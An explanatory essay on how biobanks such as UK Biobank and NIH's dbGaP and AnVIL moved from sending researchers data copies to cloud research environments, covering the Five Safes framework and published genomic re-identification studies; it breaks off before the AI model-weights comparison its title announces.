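# From data downloads to cloud research environments in biobanks, and the same choice for AI model weights

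## Two ways to give researchers a biobank's data

A biobank is a research collection of biological samples and health data from many volunteers. The organisation that runs it, called the custodian, gathers the material mainly so that other people can study it. UK Biobank, a British charity with about 500,000 participants, admits researchers from universities, companies, charities and governments around the world if their project counts as health research in the public interest. A custodian can either send each research group a copy of the data or keep the data on a computing platform it controls and have the researchers work there.

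Until the late 2010s, researchers usually received copies of biobank data. UK Biobank, the US programme All of Us and the US National Institutes of Health have since moved analysis onto cloud platforms, with different rules about what researchers may take off them. AI developers face a similar choice over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They can give out the weights as a file or keep them on their own machines.

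### What a biobank holds

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. At an assessment centre, they answered questions about their health, work and habits, took cognitive tests and gave blood, urine and saliva. Staff also took measurements, including blood pressure, lung function and grip strength. According to its guide to the data, UK Biobank has since added brain, heart and body scans of 100,000 people, a week of readings from a wrist-worn activity monitor for about as many, online questionnaires on diet, pain and mental health, and a continuing link to national records of hospital admissions, cancers and deaths. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, added the complete DNA sequence of nearly everyone in the study.

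These data are participant-level, with one record per person rather than totals or averages. A researcher can link a participant's gene variant to their heart scan and to a hospital admission ten years later.

Researchers are not supposed to learn who the participants are, so they receive de-identified data, which means participant-level data without names, addresses and similar identifiers. According to a report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), staff hold back dates of birth, health service numbers, rare occupations and free text from clinical notes. They also blur the faces in brain scans and replace each home address with a square one kilometre wide, or ten kilometres where few people live. A person may still be recognisable from the remaining data, so the custodian still has to protect it. A genome in particular singles out its owner, though anyone trying to identify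 that person would need a second sequence with a name attached for comparison. The committee knew of no participant who had been re-identified without their own help, but it did not say re-identification was impossible.

### Why summary statistics are not enough

Take a small table, invented for illustration. It has 500,000 rows, one per participant, and ten columns: blood pressure, copies of a certain gene variant (none, one or two), age, sex, body mass index, cigarettes a day, alcohol, exercise, years of schooling, and whether the person takes blood pressure tablets. A researcher wants to know whether the variant raises blood pressure, other things being equal, and fits a linear regression:

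blood pressure = b0 + b1 × (copies of the variant) + b2 × age + … + b9 × (takes tablets) + error

The computer finds the ten coefficients, b0 to b9, that minimize the total squared error over all 500,000 people. It reports each coefficient with a standard error and a p-value, plus the number of people. This reduces five million cells to thirty-one summary statistics, which are results computed over many participants. A genome-wide association study repeats much the same calculation for a very large number of variants. *Reconstructing SNP allele and genotype frequencies from GWAS summary statistics* lists what is usually published for each variant: an effect size, a standard error, a p-value and the sample sizes.

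It would be much simpler for the custodian to run the regression itself and publish the thirty-one numbers, but a second researcher could not use them to test whether the variant matters only in smokers, or whether the tablets are hiding its effect and the treated patients should be excluded. Both questions require going back to the rows and grouping them differently. Medical statisticians know this problem from pooling clinical trials. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* says that individual records allow more accurate work on subgroups, better handling of missing values and adjustment for confounding variables, and *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* warns that aggregate figures limit which analyses are possible.

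Researchers don't always need individual records. *Using Summary Statistics to Model Multiplicative Combinations of Initially Analyzed Phenotypes* (Wolf, Westra and Tintle, 2021) shows how to approximate some new analyses from old results, including analyses that adjust for different variables. *WebGWAS* (Zietz, Gisladottir and colleagues, 2026) calls the summary statistics that biobanks have published invaluable, partly because they spare researchers the cost and privacy worries of handling individual records. But someone must have had those records to compute the statistics, and *WebGWAS* also says that a genome-wide study requires them.

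### Sending a copy

Whether researchers download the data or analyse them in the cloud, UK Biobank starts with controlled access, which means it admits only applicants whose identity, institution and purpose it has approved. The institution must show a record of genuine health research and must not work from a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Applicants describe their project and say which data they want, and staff check each researcher.

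The institution then signs a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement (MTA), in which it promises to protect the data, not to share them, and eventually to delete them. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) gives the applicant 90 days to sign and pay the access charge. The institution is the contracting party and is responsible for the conduct of everyone on the project. The lead researcher signs only to confirm that they have read and understood the terms.

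Under the download arrangement, the researcher copies the table to a university server and runs the regression there, in any software the group chooses. The project normally lasts three years, after which UK Biobank reminds the project lead to delete the data and confirm the deletion. If the lead doesn't respond, UK Biobank contacts the institution.

Once researchers have downloaded a copy of the data, the custodian can monitor its use only indirectly. Institutions file annual reports, and UK Biobank compares their publications with the purpose it approved. The contract also allows audits. None of these checks would let UK Biobank see an analysis as it runs, or a colleague from the next office opening the file.

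Correcting downloaded data is also awkward. If one clinic's blood pressure readings turn out to be wrong, UK Biobank can issue a corrected table and ask everyone to switch, but the faulty one remains usable on every server that has it.

Withdrawals raise the same difficulty with more at stake. A participant may leave UK Biobank at any time without giving a reason, and may ask that their data not be used again. The custodian can then delete the participant's row from its table, but each research group has to delete it from its own copy. *Genomic ascertainment*, a study of inherited variants in one gene, used data that UK Biobank had released in July 2024 and excluded participants who had withdrawn as of August 2025. The system should work this way, but it depends on each team removing the data.

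UK Biobank can revoke permission, ban an institution from further data and go to court over the contract, but it cannot access or delete data the institution has already downloaded. The Oversight Committee counted about 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended, despite reminders. Many of them may well have deleted everything and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank could not tell which.

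### Bringing the researcher to the data

The alternative is a trusted research environment (TRE), a secured computing platform where approved researchers can analyse data but may not take it away. English health bodies call this a "secure data environment". Access still requires an application and a contract. The researcher then logs in, finds the table in a project workspace, and runs the regression on machines that the custodian or its contractor controls. Afterwards, the researcher asks to take out the thirty-one numbers.

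Moving a file out of a platform is called egress. A strict platform holds every outgoing file for inspection at a checkpoint called an airlock. Genomics England, which holds genomes and medical records for research, runs one. Its *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock* compares the platform to "a reading library rather than a lending library". The airlock team checks whether the material could identify anyone and whether it matches the approved project. *What you can and can't export* asks researchers to request only final results, preferably in aggregate, and no more than the research requires.

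The regression result should pass such a check easily, and the table of 500,000 rows should fail it. Some summaries are harder to judge. If a count of heavy smokers by age and sex has only two people in one cell, a neighbour might recognise them. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a platform for NHS patient records, first apply disclosure controls to their own results, which trained checkers then review (*Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*). Typical controls, which UK Biobank also recommends for publications, are rounding counts to a base of at least five and suppressing very small ones.

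For Genomics England, the airlock also enforces the terms of participants' consent, which let researchers view and analyse the data but take away only the results.

The custodian keeps far more control over the data in a cloud research environment than with downloads, though it has to use that control. It can log what each account does. UK Biobank's contractor watched for unusual downloads and raised alerts, but the Oversight Committee points out that it could at best detect copies that had already left. The custodian can also correct a faulty column in every workspace, because all the workspaces are on the custodian's system.

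UK Biobank has been slow to use its cloud platform to enforce participants' withdrawals. It opened the platform, called the Research Analysis Platform (UKB-RAP), to all researchers in 2021 and now provides its data there. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* dates the first tool for removing withdrawn participants from a project to October 2025, and researchers could choose whether to use it. Enforcement was due to start on 1 April 2026, when a project would lose access to files containing a withdrawn person's data until the researchers completed an update. For most of the time the platform has existed, participants who withdrew have therefore relied on each research team to remove their data, much as they did when researchers downloaded it.

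The platform makes the clearest difference when access has to be revoked, because the custodian can switch off the account. In April 2026, UK Biobank switched off every account after data exported from the UKB-RAP turned up for sale. BioNews later reported a plan to reopen in phases from September. The closure could not cut off access to the copies that about 1,200 unfinished projects still held from the years when researchers downloaded the data.

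A custodian cannot recall a result, whether researchers download the data or analyze it in a cloud environment. If a participant withdraws after a regression is published, its coefficients still include that person's tiny contribution.

### The Five Safes

People who design data access usually use the Five Safes to compare arrangements. This framework divides the problem into projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed it in 2003 to describe its secure research facility, and it now has official standing in genomics. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how publicly funded holders of genomes should give access. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the guidance's security measures as based on the Five Safes.

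In *The 'Five Safes'*, Ritchie asks a question under each heading, to be considered first on its own and then together with the other four. The table paraphrases his questions, and its examples for the download arrangement come from UK Biobank's account of its own practice.

| Heading | Question | When researchers download | When they work on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | UK Biobank approves only health research in the public interest | The same |
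| Safe people | Can we trust these researchers to use the data properly? | UK Biobank vets every researcher | The same |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves give someone away? | UK Biobank removes names and birth dates | The same, or the custodian offers more detail |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work limit unauthorised use? | The institution promises to keep its copy secure | The custodian controls the machines and the accounts |
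| Safe outputs | Could the results give someone away? | UK Biobank reviews publications | Checkers can inspect files before they leave |

Moving from downloads to a cloud platform has to change only where researchers use the data. The same researchers can work on the same project with the same de-identified data, but on a machine the custodian controls. The move may also change how outputs are checked. With downloads, any review of publications comes long after the participant-level data have left. A platform creates a single exit where someone could check outputs before release, but a custodian can choose to build the platform without this checkpoint, known as an airlock.

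For the years when researchers downloaded its data, UK Biobank's example of a safe setting was its contract, which had strict security requirements. This seems a generous use of the term, because a contract is a promise about a setting that somebody else runs, and Ritchie asks whether the facility limits misuse. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) limits the question to technical controls on access, and the contract would hardly count as one. Ritchie treats safety as a scale and does not demand a maximum score under every heading. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* likewise describes adjustable controls. But Ritchie does want the data holder to be open about which controls it is doing without.

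A custodian that trusts its research environment can also remove less detail from the data. Genomics England says that its airlock allows it to offer a richer dataset than it otherwise could. Researchers get more detailed data in return for the inconvenience of working inside the environment.

### Three things people call "the cloud"

None of this follows from the word "cloud", which refers only to where the data is stored. The next sections place each platform on a three-point scale.

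In the most open cloud arrangement, approved users may copy the data. The International Cancer Genome Consortium's security guidance (ICGC, 2021) covers controlled data that institutions have received and keep in their own storage or in cloud systems. For the table of 500,000 people, this is still the download arrangement, but the copy is on a rented server instead of the university's.

An intermediate option is to forbid researchers from taking the data out without technically preventing it. Researchers sign a contract and complete training, but they can still copy the files. The rule restrains honest people and gives the custodian grounds to punish anyone who breaks it.

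In the most closed environments, a technical control either blocks downloads or holds files in a staging area, called an airlock, until a checker releases them.

A platform can enforce some of its rules technically and others only by policy. In 2024 UK Biobank made the files it supplied on the UKB-RAP non-downloadable, which is a technical control. It still let researchers download files they had made themselves, since journals require results. A researcher could open the table of 500,000 rows, change it slightly and save it under a new name, and it would then count as a file the researcher had made. At about five characters a cell, it would come to some 25 megabytes, which is easy to download. Only policy forbade taking it out, because no system checked whether a "result" contained one row per person. UK Biobank's planned airlock, the Output Checking System, is meant to close that gap.

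Even a good airlock inspects only files, so it can't stop a researcher from photographing data on the screen or writing it down. Genomics England, the strictest of these platforms, still relies on a rule to protect anything small enough to copy by hand. It forbids transcribing data and taking screenshots, under threat of a ban for the whole institution.

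## 2007 to 2017: approved researchers download their own copies

### Why copying was normal

Geneticists had long been used to sharing data openly. In 1991 two US agencies behind the Human Genome Project, the National Human Genome Research Institute and the Department of Energy, adopted a joint policy of rapid public release. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (2014) describes the culture of openness that developed around the project. At first, the project protected privacy by de-identifying the data, removing identifying labels before putting the DNA online.

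Clinical researchers were traditionally less open, sharing data on their participants' health only with a limited group of collaborators, according to *The NCBI dbGaP database of genotypes and phenotypes* (Mailman, Feolo and colleagues, 2007). Genome-wide association studies needed both genetic and health data and were expensive to run, so NIH wanted outside researchers to be able to reuse the ones it had paid for. A policy it published in August 2007 set up a central repository for them. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* (2010) objects that the policy could burden researchers who had started their projects outside NIH and came under its rules only through a collaborator.

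Against this background, letting any approved outside researcher download the records was generous, and it was also practical. One of the larger early datasets, from the Framingham Heart Study, covered about 9,500 people. With 500,000 genetic variants per person and two bits per variant, their genotypes take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a DVD. University groups had computers that could handle this, with their own software already installed.

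### How NIH's archive released data

The repository was the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, or dbGaP. Phenotypes are observed traits such as blood pressure or a diagnosis. NIH's National Library of Medicine opened dbGaP's public section in December 2006 with two studies. Requests for individual records began in late May 2007, and the library expected the first downloads around 9 June (National Library of Medicine, 2007).

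Anyone could read the study documents and summary figures. To get participant-level data, a principal investigator had to apply, and an official at their institution had to co-sign the request. The form included a data use certification, in which they promised to use the data only for the stated project, not to share them with anyone else, and not to try to identify or contact participants.

The request then went to a data access committee at the NIH institute that had sponsored the study. Mailman and colleagues say that criteria varied between committees, but all of them checked whether the research fitted the participants' consent and whether the applicant would keep to the terms. Junior researchers could not apply on their own, though they could work on the lab's copy if the application named them. A collaborator at another university had to apply separately.

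After approval, the investigator logged in and downloaded encrypted files, and the laboratory became responsible for their security. NIH's *Security Best Practices* (2007) required a server that was not directly reachable from the internet, and encryption on any laptop holding the data. It advised researchers to treat a disc or flash drive of data "as though it were cash". It came with checklists for configuring Windows and Linux computers, and one for Macs was still under development. The investigator had to keep the original encrypted files, track every copy or extract, and destroy the individual records at the end, which at a minimum meant deleting the files and emptying the recycle bin.

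When participants' consent changed, dbGaP issued a new version of the participant list and offered only that version for download. Copies that researchers had already downloaded did not change.

### Finding one person in a study's averages

The first serious challenge to these arrangements concerned the summary figures that NIH had left open to everyone. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) described a forensic method for testing whether a particular person's DNA is present in a sample that many people have touched. The same method can test whether a person's DNA is included in a table of averages from a genetic study.

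It uses single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. If the two possible letters are A and B, the share of A in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1, because a person carries two copies of most SNPs. The share of A across a group, called the allele frequency, can be any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone has Anna's genotypes, the published allele frequencies of a study, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP, they compute

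D = |Anna − reference| − |Anna − study|

The first term is Anna's distance from the reference population and the second is her distance from the study group. If Anna took part, her DNA shifted the study's frequencies very slightly towards her, so D tends to be positive. If she did not, the study and the reference should on average be equally far from her, so D should average zero.

Anna's effect on the frequency at any single SNP is too small to detect. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, suppose she carries two copies of A at a SNP where A's reference frequency is 0.30. Her presence raises the expected frequency from 0.30 to 0.3007. Chance differences in who else joined the study typically move the frequency by about 0.010 in either direction, roughly fifteen times as much.

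The test works because it adds up a great many SNPs. It divides the average of D by its standard error:

T = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √number of SNPs)

The random movements largely cancel out, while Anna's pull is always towards her own genotype. If every SNP in the example had a reference frequency of 0.30 and varied independently, T would be about 3 with 10,000 SNPs, 6 with 50,000 and 20 with 500,000. T rarely exceeds 3 by chance. Real values would be lower because neighbouring SNPs are correlated and the reference is never a perfect match, but T would still rise as more SNPs were included.

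Homer and colleagues first tested it in simulations, drawing groups of 10 to 1,000 people from 1,423 members of a British cohort. They found that 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect people who made up between 10% and 0.1% of a mixture. They then mixed real DNA and measured it on commercial genotyping chips. Some mixtures combined 41 or 47 people of interest with 184 others, and in the most diluted ones each person of interest supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, the test picked out everyone it should have, with no false positives. In mixtures of only two people, it also flagged the contributors' close relatives, so a parent's genotypes could be enough to find a son or daughter.

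The laboratory version was harder because the chips add measurement noise that a published table of frequencies doesn't have. But the experiments used reference populations that matched the mixtures well, and someone investigating a stranger in a real study might not have a good match.

### NIH closes the summary tables

On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, NIH removed the aggregate files from the public part of dbGaP and from a cancer genetics site. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) explains that someone with a person's genotypes could use the allele frequencies for patients and healthy controls to work out which group that person had been in. Being found in the patient group reveals a diagnosis. Researchers could still get the files, but they now had to apply for them, as they did for individual records.

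NIH's fact sheet (2008) points out that an attacker would already need at least 10,000 SNPs from the target, which few people outside research could obtain at the time, and that NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used the method on its data. It also reports that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute had withdrawn similar files. Some scientists thought the response was worse than the risk itself. Brad Malin, a genetic privacy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told American Scientist (*DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*) that the change would hinder ordinary bioinformatics researchers looking for correlations.

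The restriction lasted for years. In 2013, *The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) and PheGenI*, by Tryka, Hao and colleagues, still listed aggregate genotype data among the files that required approval, and dbGaP removed counts and frequencies from the analyses it showed to the public. But researchers went on publishing summary results in journals, as NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* later acknowledged, so anyone who wanted to try the test could still find data for it.

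### From a genome to a surname

Homer's test checks whether a known person is in a study, whereas Gymrek and colleagues (2013) started with an unnamed genome and looked for a name. Men usually inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father. Amateur genealogists had posted Y-chromosome results online next to their surnames, so the researchers could read the same markers in publicly available genomes and look for a match. For some men this produced a likely surname, and adding the man's age and home state could narrow the search to a few people. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* lists linking surnames to genomes among the concerns about NIH's sharing policy.

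Surname inference weakens UK Biobank's reassurance that identifying a participant would require a second, named sequence, because the named source can be a distant cousin who has never heard of the biobank.

Homer's test used averages, and Gymrek's search used genomes that anyone could download, so neither result involved a leak from an approved laboratory or an approved researcher abusing a copy. Keeping participant-level data on a platform would not have stopped Homer's test, because a platform is supposed to let summary results out. Under the Five Safes, the test is a problem of safe outputs.

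The two results do, however, undermine de-identification as the main protection for a downloaded copy. Someone with the file doesn't need Homer's statistics. If they also have a person's genotypes from another source, they can look for the matching row. Lin and colleagues had shown in 2004 that 30 to 80 SNPs can single out an individual, and a typical file held hundreds of thousands. Removing names still helped against casual curiosity, but against a determined person with a second source of DNA data, participants relied on researchers' promise not to identify them and on the laboratory's security.

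NIH tightened access to the averages but continued to send individual records to approved laboratories as before.

### UK Biobank opens in 2012

UK Biobank chose the same basic arrangement when it opened to researchers in 2012. It had set out its access policy in 2007, while recruitment was under way, and worked out the detailed procedures between 2010 and 2012. Participants had agreed that researchers would have access on equal terms, whether they were British or foreign and whether they worked at universities or companies.

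An Access Committee led by the charity's board reviewed the applications, and approved groups downloaded their data under the Material Transfer Agreement (MTA). UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which gives this history in an annex, calls the early approach "hypothesis-testing". Researchers named their question in advance and received a dataset specific to that question.

This limited what each copy contained. A group studying whether a gene variant raises blood pressure might get the ten columns of the earlier example and have no reason to ask for the mental health questionnaire. If the file were lost or leaked, it could expose only those ten columns. Tailoring also limited research, because a researcher who noticed something odd in the data could follow it up only as far as the extract allowed.

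Genotype data changed this in 2016 and 2017. A group that has genotypes can run genome-wide studies of many diseases without choosing a variant beforehand, so requiring a narrow question in advance makes little sense for such work. The Access Committee agreed that researchers could receive broad datasets for exploratory analysis, which the report calls a "hypothesis-generating" approach. Applications from abroad rose substantially, especially from the United States.

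Researchers still downloaded the data under an MTA, but a typical copy now covered much more of each participant's life and was more likely to be held in another country. The contract that had been the main safeguard for a narrow extract now protected something close to a general-purpose research database. Because each copy was more useful to its holder, it would also have been more useful to anyone who obtained it improperly.

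Downloading was very successful at getting the data used. By mid-2024, when routine downloads ended, UK Biobank had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects involving tens of thousands of researchers. These totals include years well after 2017, and counting projects is a crude way to measure science. But UK Biobank requires each project to publish its findings and return its results for others to use, so groups without the files could benefit too. A small charity probably could not have served that many groups in the early years if it had also needed to supply their computers.

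### Could UK Biobank have kept the data in-house?

According to the 2026 report, the original choice was made because the software and computing platforms on which today's secure data environments are built "were not available" in 2012. This is plausible if read narrowly, because a commercial cloud platform ready to serve thousands of geneticists around the world would have been difficult to find.

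By 2007, it was already possible to let researchers work on confidential records without sending them copies. In 2003, researchers at the Office for National Statistics laboratory behind the Five Safes used terminals in the office's own buildings, and staff checked their results before releasing them. The SAIL Databank in Wales, which started in 2007, is a closer comparison because it holds linked health records, and its researchers analyse them through a remote desktop. The basic software was ordinary enough that NIH's 2007 security rules recommended it to laboratories whose staff worked remotely, advising them to prefer tools that displayed the data without allowing anyone to copy them.

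UK Biobank might not have been able to copy these examples cheaply. The statistics office served researchers who could travel to a British office, and SAIL supports research on the population of Wales, whereas UK Biobank had promised researchers worldwide access on equal terms. It would have needed enough computers for all its users and staff trained to check their results, and researchers would have had to give up some of their own software. Still, the early extracts were mostly tables, which don't take unusual computing power to analyse. For those extracts, cost and convenience seem to explain the downloads better than missing technology does.

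The argument from technology is even weaker for 2016 and 2017, when UK Biobank was reviewing its access policy anyway. By then Genomics England was building its own research environment for whole genomes. UK Biobank had smaller genotype files that still fitted on a university server. It expanded its datasets and continued to let approved researchers download them.

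## 2014 to 2026: NIH moves genomic data into commercial clouds

### How long it takes to copy a biobank

The genotypes that dbGaP sent out in 2007 came from chips that read a few hundred thousand chosen positions in the genome. Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of the genome's three billion letters, usually about thirty times each, and some researchers want the raw reads so they can check or repeat the analysis. Files that large are hard to send to everyone who asks.

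The time needed to copy a dataset over a network is

transfer time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

The 8 converts bytes into bits, the unit for network speeds. *Inverting the model of genomics data sharing* (Schatz, Philippakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of two sequencing collections. The extended 1000 Genomes Project holds 3,202 genomes in 73 terabytes. A release from TOPMed, a sequencing programme of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, holds 53,831 genomes in about 2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The TOPMed release therefore takes up about 37 gigabytes per person, about 300,000 times the size of one Framingham participant's chip genotypes.

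At the TOPMed rate, the 490,640 genomes in UK Biobank would take up about 18 petabytes before anyone added the body scans. So 30 petabytes is a reasonable round figure for a very large biobank. At 10 gigabits per second, one copy takes

8 × 30,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 24,000,000 seconds, or about 278 days

| Dataset | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
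| Framingham chip genotypes | 1.2 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 1000 Genomes, extended | 73 terabytes | 7 days | 16 hours |
| TOPMed release | 2 petabytes | 185 days | 19 days |
| Large biobank | 30 petabytes | 7.6 years | 278 days |

These times assume the connection runs at full speed day and night and nobody else at the university is using it. Schatz and colleagues estimate similar times, with several days for 1000 Genomes over a typical institutional connection and several weeks to several months for TOPMed.

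The custodian's own connection also limits how fast the data can be sent. If twenty universities each want the 30 petabytes and the custodian can send 10 gigabits per second in total, sending all twenty copies takes about fifteen years.

The calculation exaggerates the difficulty for many projects. The blood pressure regression needs only ten columns, which would download in seconds however large the biobank is. Most genome-wide association studies need only the called variants (a list of where each participant differs from a reference genome), which take up far less space than the raw reads. Size becomes a real obstacle for groups that want to reprocess the reads or search everyone's full sequence.

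Storage is also expensive. *Novel bioinformatic developments for exome sequencing* put the 2016 price of cloud storage at just under $100 per terabyte per month, and the price of downloading a terabyte from a cloud at about $120. At those prices, storing 30 petabytes would cost up to $3 million a month, and twenty institutions with a copy each would together pay up to $60 million a month. Universities with their own disks might pay less, but each would still be paying to store a duplicate of the same files. Schatz and colleagues add that every institution has to install and maintain the same software, and that groups using conflicting versions of a tool or dataset can reach invalid results.

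### The cancer cloud pilots

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a collection of molecular data from 20 types of tumour. In January 2014, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, expected the atlas to reach 2.5 petabytes, according to Route Fifty's *NCI cracks open cancer research by moving it to the cloud* (2014). Most universities and drug companies could not afford the computers and network connections to download and process that much data, so NCI planned to fund three pilot platforms that would each put the data and the computing power in one place.

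The contractors were the Broad Institute, the Institute for Systems Biology and Seven Bridges Genomics, according to slides on the website of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The contracts ran from September 2014 to September 2016. The Institute for Systems Biology, whose partners included Google, had a contract worth $6.5 million over up to two years, according to its *ISB Awarded $6.5 Million NIH Contract to Develop 'Cancer Genomics Cloud'*. Seven Bridges opened the first platform to researchers on 16 February 2016, about seventeen months after the work began (Seven Bridges, 2016).

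*A Comprehensive Infrastructure for Big Data in Cancer Research* describes how NCI gave early users credits for computing and storage. Some went to a postdoctoral researcher in Alabama who studied tumour suppressor genes across many cancers. NCI had users like her in mind, junior scientists at smaller institutes who could now work on the whole atlas without first finding a petabyte of disk space. The pilots later became permanent as the NCI Cloud Resources.

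Some institutions continued to download the data. *TCGA Expedition*, published in 2016, describes software that the University of Pittsburgh used to download, organise and store the atlas, which by then exceeded 1.2 petabytes. Pittsburgh had contributed some of the tumours and wanted to link their molecular data to the same patients' de-identified health records. A shared cloud could save the university disk space, but it did not contain those records. NCI also still offered downloads, and its slides list them alongside analysis in the clouds.

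### NIH lets researchers rent computers

NIH had commissioned the NCI pilot platforms, but researchers with dbGaP data were not free to put it on a commercial cloud until March 2015, when NIH changed its rules. In a position statement dated 23 March, NIH (2015) explained that cloud security had improved over the previous several years and that genomic data had grown in volume and complexity. NIH formally announced the change on 27 March in its *Notice for Use of Cloud Computing Services* (2015).

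Researchers still had to ask permission, naming the cloud provider in their data access request and explaining how the project would use it. The provider's systems had to meet both NIH's and the university's security rules. The university remained responsible if something went wrong, even though Amazon or Google owned the machines.

Researchers were still downloading their own copies of the data. Renting cloud space helped laboratories that lacked computers, but it did not prevent duplication, because two groups with the same approval could each store the same files.

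In 2018, NIH tried to make renting cloud services cheaper through a programme called STRIDES. It announced the programme on 24 July, with Google Cloud as the first partner, to reduce "economic and technological barriers" to working on large datasets (NIH, 2018). Amazon joined in October (NIH, 2018), and Microsoft joined later. STRIDES is a purchasing scheme through which NIH staff and NIH-funded researchers can obtain cloud services. It is sometimes described as a platform, but NIH's *About STRIDES* states that "there is no 'STRIDES cloud'". NIH encourages researchers and staff to use the scheme but does not require it.

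### How AnVIL works

NHGRI went further the same year and funded a shared platform, the Genomic Data Science Analysis, Visualization, and Informatics Lab-space (AnVIL), through the Broad Institute and Johns Hopkins University (NHGRI, 2022). Schatz and colleagues, who built AnVIL, say it inverts the usual model of data sharing because the data stay in one place and researchers connect to them remotely.

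That place is Google's commercial cloud, though the team planned to add other providers. A researcher starts at a public portal, where anyone can see a summary of each dataset. If she wants genomes from people with high blood pressure, she can look up which studies have them. She then applies for the individual records, either to an NIH data access committee through dbGaP or to the research consortium that manages the dataset. Applications through dbGaP still follow the 2007 procedure.

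She then signs in through the NIH Research Auth Service, which sends AnVIL a list of the datasets she is approved to open, in a standard format called a passport. AnVIL uses this list to determine what to show her. The other NIH cloud platforms accept the same login, so she does not need a separate account for each.

She works in a workspace, a shared area open to her and her approved collaborators. Each workspace has its own cloud storage and a spreadsheet-like table, perhaps with one row per participant. For large files, the table contains links to where the data is stored, so a workspace can list 10,000 genomes without holding copies of them. She can write a batch job that runs the same steps on every row, or work interactively in common tools such as R and Jupyter notebooks. The programs read the original files through the links and save their results in the workspace.

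NHGRI funds the platform, but researchers generally have to pay for their own computing. Schatz and colleagues report that one common task, turning a person's raw reads into called variants, takes less than a day and costs less than $5 per genome. For 10,000 genomes, the cost could approach $50,000, but the waiting time would stay about the same because the cloud can supply thousands of processors at once. A university cluster might have a few dozen or a few hundred available.

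Whether that is a good price depends on who paid for computing before. Universities often buy computing clusters from central funds, so a laboratory may never have been billed for using one. In the cloud, the laboratory's bill is hard to predict, and a badly written job can run up a large charge before anyone notices. Schatz and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about costs stops many researchers from moving to the cloud. They were developing budgeting templates and spending limits, and had started a program that gives cloud credits to researchers and teachers.

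The paper reports that AnVIL holds more than 280,000 genomes from over 240 cohorts and has more than 15,000 users. But by August 2021, only about 1,950 users had run computations, in some 240 workspaces. The two user counts may come from slightly different dates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the 15,000 came to browse the catalogue or take a course.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute has a similar platform called BioData Catalyst, which holds the Framingham Heart Study among others. It shares some of AnVIL's software for identifying users and locating files. Since late 2019, NIH has been trying to make these platforms work together, so that a researcher could compare Framingham participants on BioData Catalyst with patients on another platform without moving either set of files. By early 2022, AnVIL, BioData Catalyst, the cancer platforms and a children's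 disease platform together gave researchers access to almost 8 petabytes of data. Researchers who used several platforms still had to learn each one's interface and policies, and studies sometimes recorded the same trait in different units.

### Approved users may still download

AnVIL's data browser lets researchers explore, submit and download files, so they don't have to leave the data on the platform. GTEx, one of its most popular datasets, measures how active each gene is in different human tissues. In 2020, NHGRI received 1,237 requests for GTEx's controlled-access data and approved 86% of them. Cloud companies usually charge for moving files out, so the AnVIL team placed a second copy of the raw GTEx data at an academic computing centre, where authorised users could download it for free.

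Researchers can still download NIH's controlled-access data more generally. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) sets out the security standard for computers that hold downloads approved under new or renewed dbGaP requests. *Building an Interoperable Rare Disease Multi-omic Resource* (2026) describes a dataset on AnVIL that researchers can analyse either in the cloud or on their own institution's machines. In September 2026, NIH's chief information officer wrote in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* (Falvella, 2026) that the same protection should apply whether researchers process the data in an NIH repository or on their institution's systems.

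Charges for moving data out of a cloud discourage some copying, but they are poorly suited to protecting participants because they depend on the size of the data rather than its sensitivity. At the 2016 price, moving out 2 petabytes of raw reads would cost about $240,000, while moving out the earlier 25-megabyte table of 500,000 people would cost a third of a cent. A health record is tiny compared with a genome, but it may well be the part that a participant would least like a stranger to read.

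AnVIL is therefore a cloud platform but not a trusted research environment (TRE), and it belongs at the open end of the three-point scale. Its security is good in other respects. Schatz and colleagues describe logs of who opened which data, audits by outside specialists and monitoring for unusual activity, and consider these better than what many small university clusters could offer. These controls can detect an intruder or record what an approved user did, but the paper describes no airlock.

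This fits NIH's first reasons for using the cloud, mainly the size of the files and the cost of handling them. If researchers moved to a platform because the files were too big for most of them to copy, the custodian had little reason to stop the few who could. By contrast, All of Us, another NIH programme, which began enrolling participants nationally in 2018, did not offer downloads.

### A stricter standard for local copies

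Since 2025, NIH has tightened its terms but still allows researchers to download data. It now bases its security rules for the computers that hold downloaded copies on NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information.

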